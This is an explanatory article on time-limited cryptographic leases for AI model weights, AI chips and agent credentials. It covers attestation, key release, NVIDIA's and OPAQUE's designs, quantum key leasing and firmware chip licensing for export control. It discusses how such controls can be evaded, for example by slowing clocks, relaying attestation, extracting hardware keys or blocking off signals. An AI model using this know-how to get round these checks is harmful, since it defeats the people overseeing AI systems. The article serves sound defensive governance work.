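# Ephemeral key leases: time-limited cryptographic authority to run AI models

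## What an ephemeral key lease is

An ephemeral key lease is a short-lived cryptographic grant that lets a machine or program do something with an AI model and expires unless the issuer renews it. Depending on the lease, without a current one a server cannot decrypt the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a chip will not compute, or an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) cannot use a tool. The idea comes from distributed computing, where engineers have used leases to manage shared files since the late 1980s. Researchers in AI security and AI governance have adopted it as a way for developers or regulators to keep some control over models and chips in someone else's facilities.

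A bank might run another company's model in its own data centre. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference (running a trained model inside protected hardware) lists the model owner as one of three parties to such a computation. With an unencrypted copy of the weights, the bank, or a thief in its server room, could run the model indefinitely without the owner's permission. The owner therefore delivers the weights encrypted. The bank can store and copy the files, but it needs a key to run the model, and the owner provides that key for one day at a time.

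The developer is the *issuer*, which grants leases and can decline to renew them. The *holder* is the party or program that the lease authorises, in this case the software on the bank's servers that loads and runs the model. The *enforcement point* is whatever checks the lease and stops the work when the lease is missing or spent. Here it is a protected area of the processor, containing a small piece of code that tracks the time.

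Each day, the bank's software sends the developer a request with a report that identifies the hardware and software it is running on. If the report matches a configuration the developer has approved, the developer makes the grant by sending the key, encrypted so that only that protected area can open it, and a signed *term* of 24 hours. The software then decrypts the weights into protected memory and answers the bank's queries without further involvement from the developer. Some hours before the term ends, the software sends a new request, and a *renewal* starts another day. If no renewal arrives, the lease lapses and the enforcement point erases the key and the decrypted weights, leaving the bank with only the encrypted files it started with.

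The key itself does not expire. "Ephemeral" describes how long the protected hardware keeps it, and a leaked copy would still decrypt the files after every lease had lapsed. Daily renewal is not yet standard practice. *Amulet* (2025), a design for protecting models on users' own devices, describes the usual sequence as an encrypted download, a check of the device and decryption inside protected hardware. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which concerns small add-ons to a model, still leaves authorisation with an explicit period of validity to future work.

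### Definition and origin

A lease has three defining properties: access begins by agreement between issuer and holder, it ends without further action by the issuer, and it continues only if the holder asks and the issuer agrees. This definition follows Aoki and Woodruff's *Making Space for Stories*, which is about letting people give out a phone contact that expires. They preferred leases to access tokens that one side alone can revoke or let expire, because such tokens put the whole burden of refusal on the person who wants to be left alone. They also liked that the other person could not tell a refusal from forgetfulness. That ambiguity is a problem in a data centre, where an operator whose model has stopped needs to know whether the issuer refused to renew the lease or the issuer's server crashed.

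Aoki and Woodruff took the concept from computer file systems, where Gray and Cheriton introduced it in *Leases* (1989). A workstation works faster if it caches files locally, but a cached copy goes stale when someone changes the original on the server. Gray and Cheriton's solution was to give each workstation a lease, which grants "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In their example, a workstation runs the typesetting program latex and obtains a 10-second lease on the program's file. If it runs latex again five seconds later, it can use the local copy without contacting the server, but once the lease expires it must contact the server first. If an administrator installs a new version of latex, the server delays the change until every leaseholder has approved it. If a workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits only until that workstation's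 lease expires, which takes at most 10 seconds. Gray and Cheriton saw this as an example of a general principle, that a system with reasonably accurate clocks can infer things from the passage of time alone.

Yin, Alvisi and colleagues adapted leases to large, geographically scattered networks in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, and tested them on recorded web accesses. Software engineers later applied leases to secrets, such as the passwords and access keys that HashiCorp's Vault gives to programs. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that every secret Vault generates on demand carries a lease with a "time to live" in seconds. A program can request an extension of a particular length, but the part of Vault that manages the secret may ignore the request, so the issuer decides the term. Vault requires a lease even on data meant to stay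 valid forever, just to make programs check in.

Vault meets the second property more loosely than the 1989 file system does. When a lease expires, Vault revokes it automatically. If the lease covers access keys for Amazon's cloud, Vault does this by deleting the keys at Amazon. No person has to act, but the issuer's software does, which would be unnecessary if the lease lapsed at the holder's end.

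A larger difference between the early leases and the ones an AI developer would want is that Gray and Cheriton assumed honest workstations. Their guarantee survives crashes and lost messages, but it does not cover every "Byzantine" failure, in which a component behaves arbitrarily or falsely. They noted, for instance, that a workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that has expired by the server's clock. In 1989 a slow clock was an accident, but an operator who wants to keep a leased model running has a motive to slow the clock deliberately. An AI key lease therefore needs an enforcement point that the operator cannot tamper with, and providing one is most of the technical difficulty.

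### Lapse, revocation and the off signal

A lease has a term short enough that the issuer can tolerate misuse until it ends, and both sides expect to renew it. A long-lived key can also expire automatically, but if its term is five years, the issuer has no regular occasion to reconsider the holder's authority, and a thief who takes the key on the first day can use it for five years.

*Revocation* means cancelling a grant before its term ends. Issuers commonly do this by publishing a revocation list of the identifiers of cancelled credentials, and the checker looks up each credential there before accepting it. If the checker cannot fetch the list, or its operator prevents it from doing so, the cancellation has no effect unless the checker stops accepting credentials. A checker that refuses to work without a list less than a day old has in effect put every credential on a one-day lease.

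A remote off signal has a worse version of the same weakness, because whoever has the machine can block the signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips in unknown locations that somebody has shielded and kept off the internet. It therefore proposes chips that stop unless they have recently received authorisation. An operator who disconnects such a machine to escape the issuer also cuts off its renewals, so its authorisation lapses without the issuer sending anything.

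Signals can fail even when nobody is cheating, as the later version of the Andrew file system shows. Andrew gave workstations copies of data with no time limit and relied on the server to notify them of changes. When the server could not reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead, and the workstation might continue using the old data. Andrew's designers added a check every ten minutes to limit the damage. Gray and Cheriton argued that a short lease would have been enough, since the server could have waited for it to expire before allowing the change.

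"Cannot be reached" needs a qualification, because a leased machine with no network connection can still work lawfully. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that chip licences can function on air-gapped machines (ones with no outside network link), since a person can carry the licence in on physical media. In the simplest procedure in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), the owner collects the chips' identification numbers and emails them to the regulator. This is workable because the holder wants the message to arrive, whereas the holder may not want an off signal to arrive.

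A lease can be slow to stop misuse. An issuer who discovers misuse an hour after granting a 24-hour lease must wait 23 hours for it to expire, whereas a revocation takes effect at once on any machine that receives it. Practical systems therefore often combine the two. IronCore Labs' *What is Key Leasing?* describes one example, software the company sells that lets a cloud vendor's customers keep control of their own encryption keys. The vendor's system keeps a leased key in memory for four hours, then discards it and must go back to the customer's key service if it needs the key again. It also checks every ten minutes whether the customer has withdrawn permission, so a revocation takes effect within ten minutes, and in five on average. But if a network fault blocks the check, the system goes on using the key until the four hours are up.

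That last rule determines what an enforcement point does when authorisation is missing or cannot be checked. It *fails closed* if it stops the work and *fails open* if it carries on. IronCore's ten-minute check fails open so that customers don't lose service whenever the connection drops, with the four-hour limit as a backstop. In *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI agents that call sensitive tools on remote servers, the gate in front of the tool refuses the call if any required check fails. A holder can evade an enforcement point that never fails closed by disconnecting it, but one that always fails closed cuts off every honest user when the issuer has an outage. Petrie therefore suggests that chip licences should last for days and that issuers should plan emergency channels such as satellite links.

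The lapse or revocation of a lease does not undo what has already happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel requests already submitted or recall information already delivered. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens that have created other tokens, or started jobs that never check the original again. In those cases, ending the original grant does not stop the other tokens or jobs.

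### The cryptography a lease relies on

A *symmetric key* both encrypts and decrypts data, so anyone who can decrypt with it can also encrypt. Symmetric encryption is fast, which suits files as large as a model's weights, but the two sides need a way to share the key in secret.

*Public-key* cryptography uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Designs for model protection generally need both symmetric and public-key encryption. In *Tessera* (2026), a scheme for chips in edge devices, the developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit symmetric key, then encrypts that key with the device's public key. The matching private key is stored in fuses on the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it.

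A *digital signature* uses the key pair in the opposite direction. The owner of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can verify who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A leased chip can therefore check a licence without storing any secrets. Petrie counts this as an advantage, because an attacker who takes the chip apart finds only a public key.

A signature alone does not prevent *replay*, the reuse of an old, once-valid lease. The usual remedy is a *nonce*, a number used only once. The device generates a random number, the issuer signs a lease for that number only, and the device rejects a lease with any other number. Petrie calculates that a new 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching one from any of 36 trillion earlier licences.

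A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's own operator should not be able to read or change. It lets the developer send a key to a machine in the bank's building without revealing it to the bank. However, commercial TEEs have known weaknesses against people with physical access to the hardware.

*Remote attestation* is a signed report that proves to a distant party which hardware and software a device is running. In *EigenAI* (2026), a system for running models with checkable results, the hardware signs a "quote" containing a cryptographic hash of the program loaded into the TEE. This hash, called a measurement, changes if any line of the program changes. EigenAI divides its decryption key among several servers, and each releases its share only to a TEE whose quote passes the check. Handing over a key on this condition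 is called *key release*. A daily key lease is key release with a time limit and a repeated check.

### The name

"Ephemeral key lease" is not an established term, and no AI paper appears to use it. It can also be confusing, because cryptographers already use "ephemeral key" for a key that two parties generate for a single session and then throw away. Published work describes the same idea under other names, which vary with what is being leased.

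For chips, the most common term is *offline licensing*, which Petrie adopted from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes these licences as keys that act like temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term *operating licences*. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) envisages a security module on each chip that needs a periodically renewed licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, classifies similar schemes as off-switches, deadman's switches and remote disablement, and describes enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical. Some of these terms are misleading. Petrie's "off-switch"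 has no off signal, and his 2024 paper says regulators "revoke" chip usage by not issuing new licences, although the existing licences simply expire.

Work on model weights uses the terms "attestation" and "key release" but usually has no term for the time limit. IronCore uses *key leasing* as a product term, but for business data rather than AI models. The terms closest to "ephemeral key lease" come from the literature on agents. Ding and colleagues write of "attested capability leases". *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) has a component named CapLease and cites Gray and Cheriton for the principle that a validity interval limits stale rights. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent receives any permission beyond its basic set as a lease, and the issuer withdraws the permission when the lease ends, whether or not the agent cooperates. In one example, the lease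 lasts 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

### What can be leased

The word "key" has two meanings in these schemes. For weights, it means a decryption key, without which the model is unreadable. For chips, it mostly means a signed permission, which doesn't decrypt any data and works only because the hardware is designed not to run without it. An agent's credential is also a permission, but the service that receives the agent's request checks the credential.

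A lease on the key to a model's weights can stop a customer, or a thief who has only the encrypted files, from running that model after the term ends. A lease on a chip's operation can stop all computation on that chip, including training or running models whose weights the issuer never controlled. A lease on an agent's credentials can stop further calls to the tools and services that accept them, but the model behind the agent keeps running.

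## Releasing a model's decryption key for a limited term

Key leases matter when a customer wants to run a developer's model on its own machines, usually to keep sensitive data in-house or to avoid paying for every query. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers does not need a lease, because it can stop serving a customer at any time. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference architecture for proprietary models (a design other companies can build from) describes the usual compromise between protecting the developer's weights with an online service and protecting the customer's data by distributing the weights openly. NVIDIA's design aims to protect both by encrypting the weights and using a key service that releases the key only after attestation.

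The architecture supplies most of the procedure that a lease needs, but NVIDIA's sequence ends when the model starts answering queries. A developer who wants a lease must add renewal and erasure.

### Encrypting the weights and approving the software

The developer first encrypts the weights and builds the software that will run them. In NVIDIA's design, this software is a disk image for a *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs inside a TEE. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* restricts the image to the inference server that runs the model, the program that requests attestation, some GPU libraries and a few supporting parts. Remote login is disabled because anyone who logged in could look for the weights.

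Next, the developer records the measurements of an approved machine. They cover the bootloader, the operating system's kernel, the drivers, the inference server and any configuration that affects the release policy, even the number of virtual processors. A verifier will later compare the real machine's measurements with these *reference values*.

An unapproved driver update is easy to notice at this stage because it changes the measurement, and the key service withholds the key until the developer approves the new version. If the developer approves software that leaks, there is no warning. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, points out that an approved application with a function for exporting the weights still has that function after it passes attestation. The customer also takes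 a risk, because NVIDIA's protections do not cover a malicious image supplied by the developer.

The developer then deposits the key and its release policy in a key management service. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* puts this service on the customer's premises, which suits a lease poorly. To stop renewals, the developer must send an instruction to a machine in the customer's building, and the customer can block it, just as it can block an off signal. The developer could avoid this by keeping the renewal service on its own premises, or by giving the customer's key service a short lease of its own. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* also allows trial and managed deployments to use an online key service run by Fortanix, which supplies this part of the design.

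### Starting and checking the machine

The customer, or a hosting company it hires, prepares the server, switches the GPU into its confidential mode and starts the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* calls this party the platform operator. The developer must rely on the operator for availability, because the operator can turn off the power, block the network or refuse to start the machine. The developer does not have to trust the operator with the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory. If the operator starts the GPU in its ordinary mode, the launch or the key release fails, and the error message includes the GPU's state.

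The verifier then sends a fresh nonce. A program inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, tied to that nonce so the operator cannot reuse an earlier valid report. The verifier needs evidence from both processors because the weights pass through both and could be exposed on an unprotected GPU even if the CPU were protected.

The verifier checks the evidence by tracing the signatures back to the chip makers' certificates and comparing the measurements with the reference values. The developer must therefore trust the chip makers and whoever administers the verifier. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a compromised administrator, who could approve a false report.

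An honest customer can fail this check if any of the certificates, reference data or revocation lists it depends on, which engineers call *collateral*, are missing or expired. NVIDIA advises air-gapped sites to store the GPU's reference data in advance. Expired collateral prevents a machine from starting under a one-time key release. A lease repeats the check at every renewal, so expired collateral can also shut down a machine that has been working properly for months.

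### Releasing the key and loading the weights

If the evidence passes, a program called the key broker confirms who is asking and sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. The developer has to trust whoever runs the broker to apply the policy and keep honest records. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* specifies a log entry for each decision with the machine's identity, the software version, the time and the reason for any refusal, but no prompts or customer data. Leaving out that data should make regular renewals easier for customers to accept, since each renewal sends a message out of a machine that handles their confidential records.

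When no key arrives, the workload fails closed. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the operator should see an error that reports either a denial or a service outage and includes the key's identifier and the policy version.

The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights into protected CPU and GPU memory, and the model begins serving. The developer then relies on the hardware's isolation and the inference software to protect the weights. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect against physical attacks or vulnerable inference code. A bug in that code could let a crafted query extract the weights even though every check had passed.

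### Renewal and lapse

NVIDIA's architecture releases the key once each time the machine starts. Its test of a key that the developer has disabled checks that decryption fails "during boot or startup". A machine that has been serving for a month has already decrypted the weights and no longer needs the key. In effect, the term lasts until the next restart, and the operator decides when that happens.

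The operator's staff also monitor regular "attestation heartbeats", signals that the checking process is still running. NVIDIA lists these as a measure of the service's health. They resemble the beginnings of a renewal system, but NVIDIA sets no rule that a missed heartbeat ends the model's access. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* includes an emergency procedure for stopping key release and recording who stopped it and why, but this affects only machines that still have to ask for the key.

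To turn this into a lease, the developer would add a renewal exchange and put a timer in the approved software. Before the term ended, the virtual machine would request a new nonce and produce new evidence, which the developer would check against its current policy. To renew the lease, the developer would need to send only a signed permission for another term, because the machine would already have the key.

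This second attestation can catch changes since the first, such as the developer no longer trusting a firmware version or the chip maker revoking a certificate. It is a poor way to detect an intruder in the running software, because the launch measurement records only what the machine loaded at startup. An attacker who takes over the inference server through a bug leaves that measurement unchanged, so the developer may renew the compromised machine's lease.

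If no permission arrives, the software must stop accepting queries and erase both the key and the decrypted weights. It must erase both because the model can keep running without the key, and the machine could use the key to decrypt the weights again from the files on disk. The software must also remove any copy it has written to storage inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA permits such copies if they are encrypted and the policy allows them. The timer needs a clock that the operator cannot slow down.

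A failed erasure may not produce an error. The developer cannot inspect the customer's protected memory. The software could send a signed statement that it has finished erasing, but that statement is only as reliable as the software.

If a lease lapses by accident, the service is interrupted and the model has to be reloaded. One of the servers on which NVIDIA validated the design has eight GPUs with about 96 gigabytes of memory each. If its storage could supply 10 gigabytes a second, refilling all 768 gigabytes would take about 77 seconds, plus the time for the checks. That delay is tolerable for many services, but the lapse would also lose any work in progress, so the software should request renewal well before the deadline.

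NVIDIA's acceptance tests would also need additions. In the existing tests, the operator tries an unapproved image, altered launch settings and an outage of the key service, starting with a harmless test key. A developer offering leases should also block the renewal traffic while the model is serving and time how long it takes to stop. It would also be useful to restore a copy of the virtual machine saved before the lease lapsed and check that it does not resume work.

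Some designs use an off-switch instead of a fixed term. Mithril Security, a confidential computing company, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, built a prototype for lending a model with an off-switch. An off-switch works as a lease only if the protected software also stops when it receives no messages from the owner.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) does include a time limit. OPAQUE released it as an open standard in September 2026, and Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the release as a developer preview with a software kit and a public set of tests. According to Siddique, the protected software must renew its authorisation at a set interval or stop serving and wipe the key.

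The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The *builder*, who made the model, and the *custodian*, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. The custodian's broker must also already have a record of which manifest applies. If the broker relied on signatures alone, a customer could write a manifest with looser conditions, sign it with its own keys and submit it with the request.

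WCM also addresses relaying. Suppose the bank runs one approved machine and one that it has modified to copy the weights. The approved machine could answer the broker's challenge while the modified one waited to collect the key. To prevent this, the approved machine generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The broker encrypts the model's key with that public key, so only the approved machine can decrypt the reply, even if the modified one intercepts it.

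The division between builder and customer is less clear for fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further on their own data). Anthropic counts the organisation that adapted a model as its owner in some cases, such as when the new training data is proprietary. But the adapted weights still contain much of the original developer's work, and that developer may want its conditions to apply to the adapted model too. WCM's tests cover the lineage of derived models as well as signatures, key release and custody while the model runs.

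The public evidence for WCM does not cover all of its listed features. Siddique ran the example with an approved measurement and then with a changed one. The broker released the key in the first case and refused it in the second because the measurement was not on the accepted list. However, the example uses made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and it loads no model. Help Net Security reports that the broker and the workload run inside a single ordinary Python program. The example therefore tests the decision rule but not whether the hardware can keep a key secret.

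The 91 public tests have the same limitation because they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A developer that passed all 91 would still need to test the machines it planned to put its weights on. OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, and that two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. The matching output is evidence that the kit behaves consistently, but not that it resists attack.

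Erasure is the least settled part. WCM specifies a genuine lease, but its published demonstration does not show the lease ending on real hardware. Siddique acknowledges that the Python code changing its state to "lapsed" does not prove that a production system has cleared its memory. Whoever deploys WCM must connect the renewal rule to the program that serves the model and find a suitable source of time.

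### Why a copied key does not expire

All of these designs go to great lengths to keep the key inside protected hardware, because ordinary encryption has no notion of time. Let *W* be the weights, *k* the key and *C* the encrypted file:

*C* = Enc(*k*, *W*)

*W* = Dec(*k*, *C*)

The second line takes only the key and the file as inputs, so its result doesn't depend on the date. A lease may include a signed statement that *k* is valid until midnight, but only a program written to check that statement will enforce it, and someone with copies of *k* and *C* can use a different program. Both are strings of bits, so anyone who can read them can copy them perfectly, and the copies will still work in ten years. Someone who has copied *W* doesn't need the key.

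A customer who keeps a decryption key and the file it opens can decrypt the weights at any time, even if the developer re-encrypts them each day under a new key derived from a master secret. The developer could instead encrypt the weights once under *k*, and then encrypt *k* under a key that changes daily. This takes much less work, because the developer re-encrypts only 32 bytes each day instead of hundreds of gigabytes, but anyone who recovers *k* once can decrypt the weights from then on without the daily keys.

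A lease on a classical key therefore binds the holder only while trusted software has sole possession of both the key and the decrypted weights. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from genuine hardware or from an attacker who has extracted the hardware's signing key. Such an attacker could pose as an approved machine and obtain the model's key through a normal request.

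One successful extraction is enough, because the weights stay the same from one lease to the next, so shortening the term from a day to an hour would not reduce the damage. A short term does limit how long a holder can keep using a model through approved software after the developer has decided to end access. That limit is useful against a bank whose contract has ended and which does not intend to break into its own servers, but much less useful against an intelligence agency with a hardware laboratory.

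Developers can also re-encrypt the weights under a new key and retire the old one, as NVIDIA's lifecycle rules provide. This helps if a thief has stolen the old key but has not yet obtained the encrypted files, because the old key cannot decrypt the new files. It does not help if someone has already decrypted a copy or kept an old file with its key, because retiring a key only stops the key service from handing it out.

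Re-encryption is more useful when the weights change. If the developer releases an improved model under a new key, a former customer with an illicit copy has only the old version. The protection this gives depends on how quickly the old version loses its value. A model with dangerous capabilities may remain dangerous after it stops being competitive.

### Leasing a quantum key

*Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a decryption key that its holder cannot copy, though the scheme needs quantum hardware. The leased key is a quantum state, and quantum mechanics rules out any general method of copying an unknown state. The holder can use the key to decrypt ordinary messages. To end the lease, the holder returns the key and the issuer tests it. If the key passes, the holder can no longer decrypt, except with negligible probability.

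A simplified version shows how this is possible. Take two ordinary keys, *k*₀ and *k*₁, either of which can decrypt the same messages, and lease out an equal superposition of the two:

(|*k*₀⟩ + |*k*₁⟩) / √2

The holder can decrypt with this state without disturbing it, because both keys give the same answer. A dishonest holder who wants a key that can be written down must measure the state, which yields *k*₀ or *k*₁ at random and destroys the superposition. When the holder returns the state, the issuer checks whether it is still the original superposition. A measured state passes this check with probability ½.

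A single state gives too little protection because a holder can cheat successfully half the time, so the issuer leases *n* such states and splits each message so that decrypting it requires all of them. A holder who measures every state then passes every test with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for *n* = 100. The full security proofs must also cover more sophisticated attacks than measuring the states one by one.

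The holder would need a quantum memory to store the key for the whole lease and a quantum computer to decrypt with it, presumably with error correction to keep its quantum state intact. Some later constructions let the issuer use an ordinary computer, but the holder still needs quantum equipment, which AI servers do not have.

Better hardware would not make this a solution for model weights, because returning the key only prevents the holder from decrypting messages that arrive afterwards. A bank that decrypted the weights on the first day would still have them as ordinary data after returning the key. Nothing forces the bank to return the key, and a quantum key still works after the term ends. However, the issuer learns whether the holder has given it up, and could keep a deposit until then.

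To lease a model in this way, the developer would have to turn the program itself into a quantum state. In *Secure Software Leasing* (2021), Ananth and La Placa proved, under common cryptographic assumptions, that no method can work for every program whose behaviour is hard to learn from its outputs. They also constructed a method for a narrow class of programs. Even if a method worked for large language models, the customer would have to run the model on a quantum computer.

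### Models that need a key to work

A more practical approach is to require the key for every calculation, not just for loading the weights. The developer trains the model to give good answers only when the chip running it has the secret key. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed such a scheme in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020). Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on. In their design, the bits of the key determine which sums the chip multiplies by −1. The developer trains the network with those sign changes in place, so the published weights work properly only on a chip that applies the same changes.

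In the reported tests, accuracy fell by between 73 and 80 per cent when someone ran the models without the key. The models were image classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models. The scheme also withstood a test attack in which a thief retrains the stolen weights on some data of his own. That result is harder to extend to other cases, because it depends on how much data and computing power the thief has.

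This scheme is attractive for a lease because a copy of the weights would no longer be enough to run the model. At the end of a term, the enforcement point could erase a short key instead of hundreds of gigabytes of weights. But the scheme stores the key permanently in the chip, where it does not expire. To support a lease, a developer would have to supply the key from outside and make the chip discard it unless a renewal arrived. Changing the key would also require producing new weights to match, and a thief who had extracted the old key could still use it with the old weights.

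## Licensing an AI chip for a limited amount of work

In offline licensing, the issuer signs a licence that allows one named chip a fixed amount of computation, and the chip stops once it has done that much. The chip checks the licence itself, so it needs no connection to the issuer while it runs. A thief gains nothing by copying the licence, because no other chip will accept it and the named chip will accept it only once. Anyone with a copy of a model's decryption key can use it on any suitable machine, but a lease on a chip doesn't depend on keeping a file secret, because nobody can copy the chip.

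### Stolen and smuggled chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. These controls apply at the point of sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they rely on someone being able to confirm later who is using a chip and detect whether the buyer has passed it on through a third country, but they provide no means of doing either. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, asked for technical proposals. In January 2024, two American think tanks published reports that included a proposal to license chips, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers for CNAS and the other by Kulp and colleagues for RAND.

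*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) explained that a stolen chip would run only until its allowance was used up, while a smuggled chip could run for longer if the smuggler submitted a false application for each new licence. An inspector who found the smuggled chip missing from its declared site could have its renewals stopped.

CNAS also suggested using the licence to put pressure on owners who refuse a legally required check on what they are computing, and to relax some export rules. A government that could disable a diverted chip might allow sales to particular customers in places where it would otherwise ban them. CNAS proposed starting with a firmware update for chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would have enclosures that show signs of tampering, and eventually ones that prevent it. The licence would also require a record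 of who owns each chip and, in some settings, physical inspections.

In RAND's version, an expired licence slows the chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance, and that the RAND team compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features on Intel's processors. The remaining 1 per cent might help an honest owner find out why a renewal failed. However, 10,000 stolen chips at that speed could still do about as much work as 100 licensed ones, if the job divides well between them.

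### A licence enforced by firmware

The CNAS and RAND reports surveyed many mechanisms and left the details of the licence open. Petrie worked out the simplest version he could, for chips that already exist. The manufacturer would deliver it as an update to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware and controls it. Each licence is a small file containing:

- the *device ID* of the chip it applies to
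- a *licence ID*, which works as a serial number
- an *allowance*, which in Petrie's example is 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock
- the regulator's *signature* on all of this

At 2 billion ticks a second, 10¹⁵ ticks take 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days.

When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence and runs four checks. The device ID must match the chip's own, so that an owner can't run thousands of chips on one licence. The licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, so that an owner can't reuse a licence. The chip needs to store only the last ID it used, but the owner has to install licences in order, because the chip will reject licence 6 once it has used licence 7. The allowance must be a reasonable number (not a negative one, for instance). Finally, the signature must match both the file and the regulator's public key.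 The public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so the owner can't substitute another key.

If the chip has no valid licence, it does no computation and sends an error message to request one. If it finds a valid licence, it records the licence ID as used and adds the licence's allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence, so an owner who has installed the next one in advance should see no interruption.

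An owner who switches off the chip loses any unused allowance, so a data centre that restarts its machines often would need more licences than its computing alone requires. To preserve the allowance, the chip would have to save the meter reading in memory that only the chip can rewrite. If it used ordinary memory, the owner could restore an old reading and use the same allowance repeatedly.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they are close to hours of use, which are easy to write rules about. But they measure activity only roughly. A chip waiting for data uses up its licence as fast as one training a model, and the cycle count doesn't show whether the chip is working on a weather forecast or a bioweapons project. Petrie accepted these limits because the aim was to switch chips on or off, not to control what they compute.

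### What the chip must already have

The scheme fails if the owner can replace the firmware. The chip must therefore verify the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. It also needs *rollback protection*, a stored minimum version number that can only increase. Without that protection, an owner could reinstall an older version that has a genuine signature but no licence check.

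The chip also needs to store its device ID and the record of used licences in memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker can't easily change. A chip without such memory could instead request authorisation with a fresh nonce each time it starts.

Petrie rates all of these features as highly important. He gives medium importance to three others: remote attestation of the chip's firmware and used licences, duplicate meters to check against each other, and seals or enclosures that reveal tampering. Attestation would also make stockpiling licences harder.

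Petrie's evidence that NVIDIA's H100 has the essential features is NVIDIA's product brief, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. He infers that the H100 must also have secure memory, because rollback protection has to store its minimum version somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of that memory is free. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, which it can write once and never erase. If it had 100 and used one per licence, the regulator could issue a licence only every 18 days over a five-year life. The product brief also doesn't show how well the features resist an owner who attacks them.

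Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and start deployment within a year. He thought the job was probably simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise a particular kind of workload.

On new chips, the manufacturer can install the firmware at the factory and set the minimum version so that earlier versions won't run. Chips already sold are harder, because someone has to persuade or compel their owners to install an update that only restricts them. Petrie suggests a legal requirement, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases. Large cloud companies would take those conditions seriously, but people who have already smuggled chips would have little reason to, so the update would mostly protect against later thefts and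 diversions.

### Thousands of separate locks

With the firmware licence, an attacker can unlock the whole chip by defeating one chain of checks. Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. If a block stops, the chip's results are wrong. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

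Each block has a lease of its own, which works as follows in Petrie's design:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and the logic it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks. The owner passes them to the issuer, which signs a separate licence for each.
4. The block checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which is part of the block's permanent wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
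5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

Because of the nonce, a block doesn't need a record of past licences, so it doesn't need the secure memory that the firmware design depends on. Each block checks the signature itself, so the controller that carries the messages can be ordinary hardware.

The blocks take up little space. Petrie starts from a published signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors a gate is 36,000 transistors. The random number generator needs only about 70 more, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share that 10,000 blocks would use is

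10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

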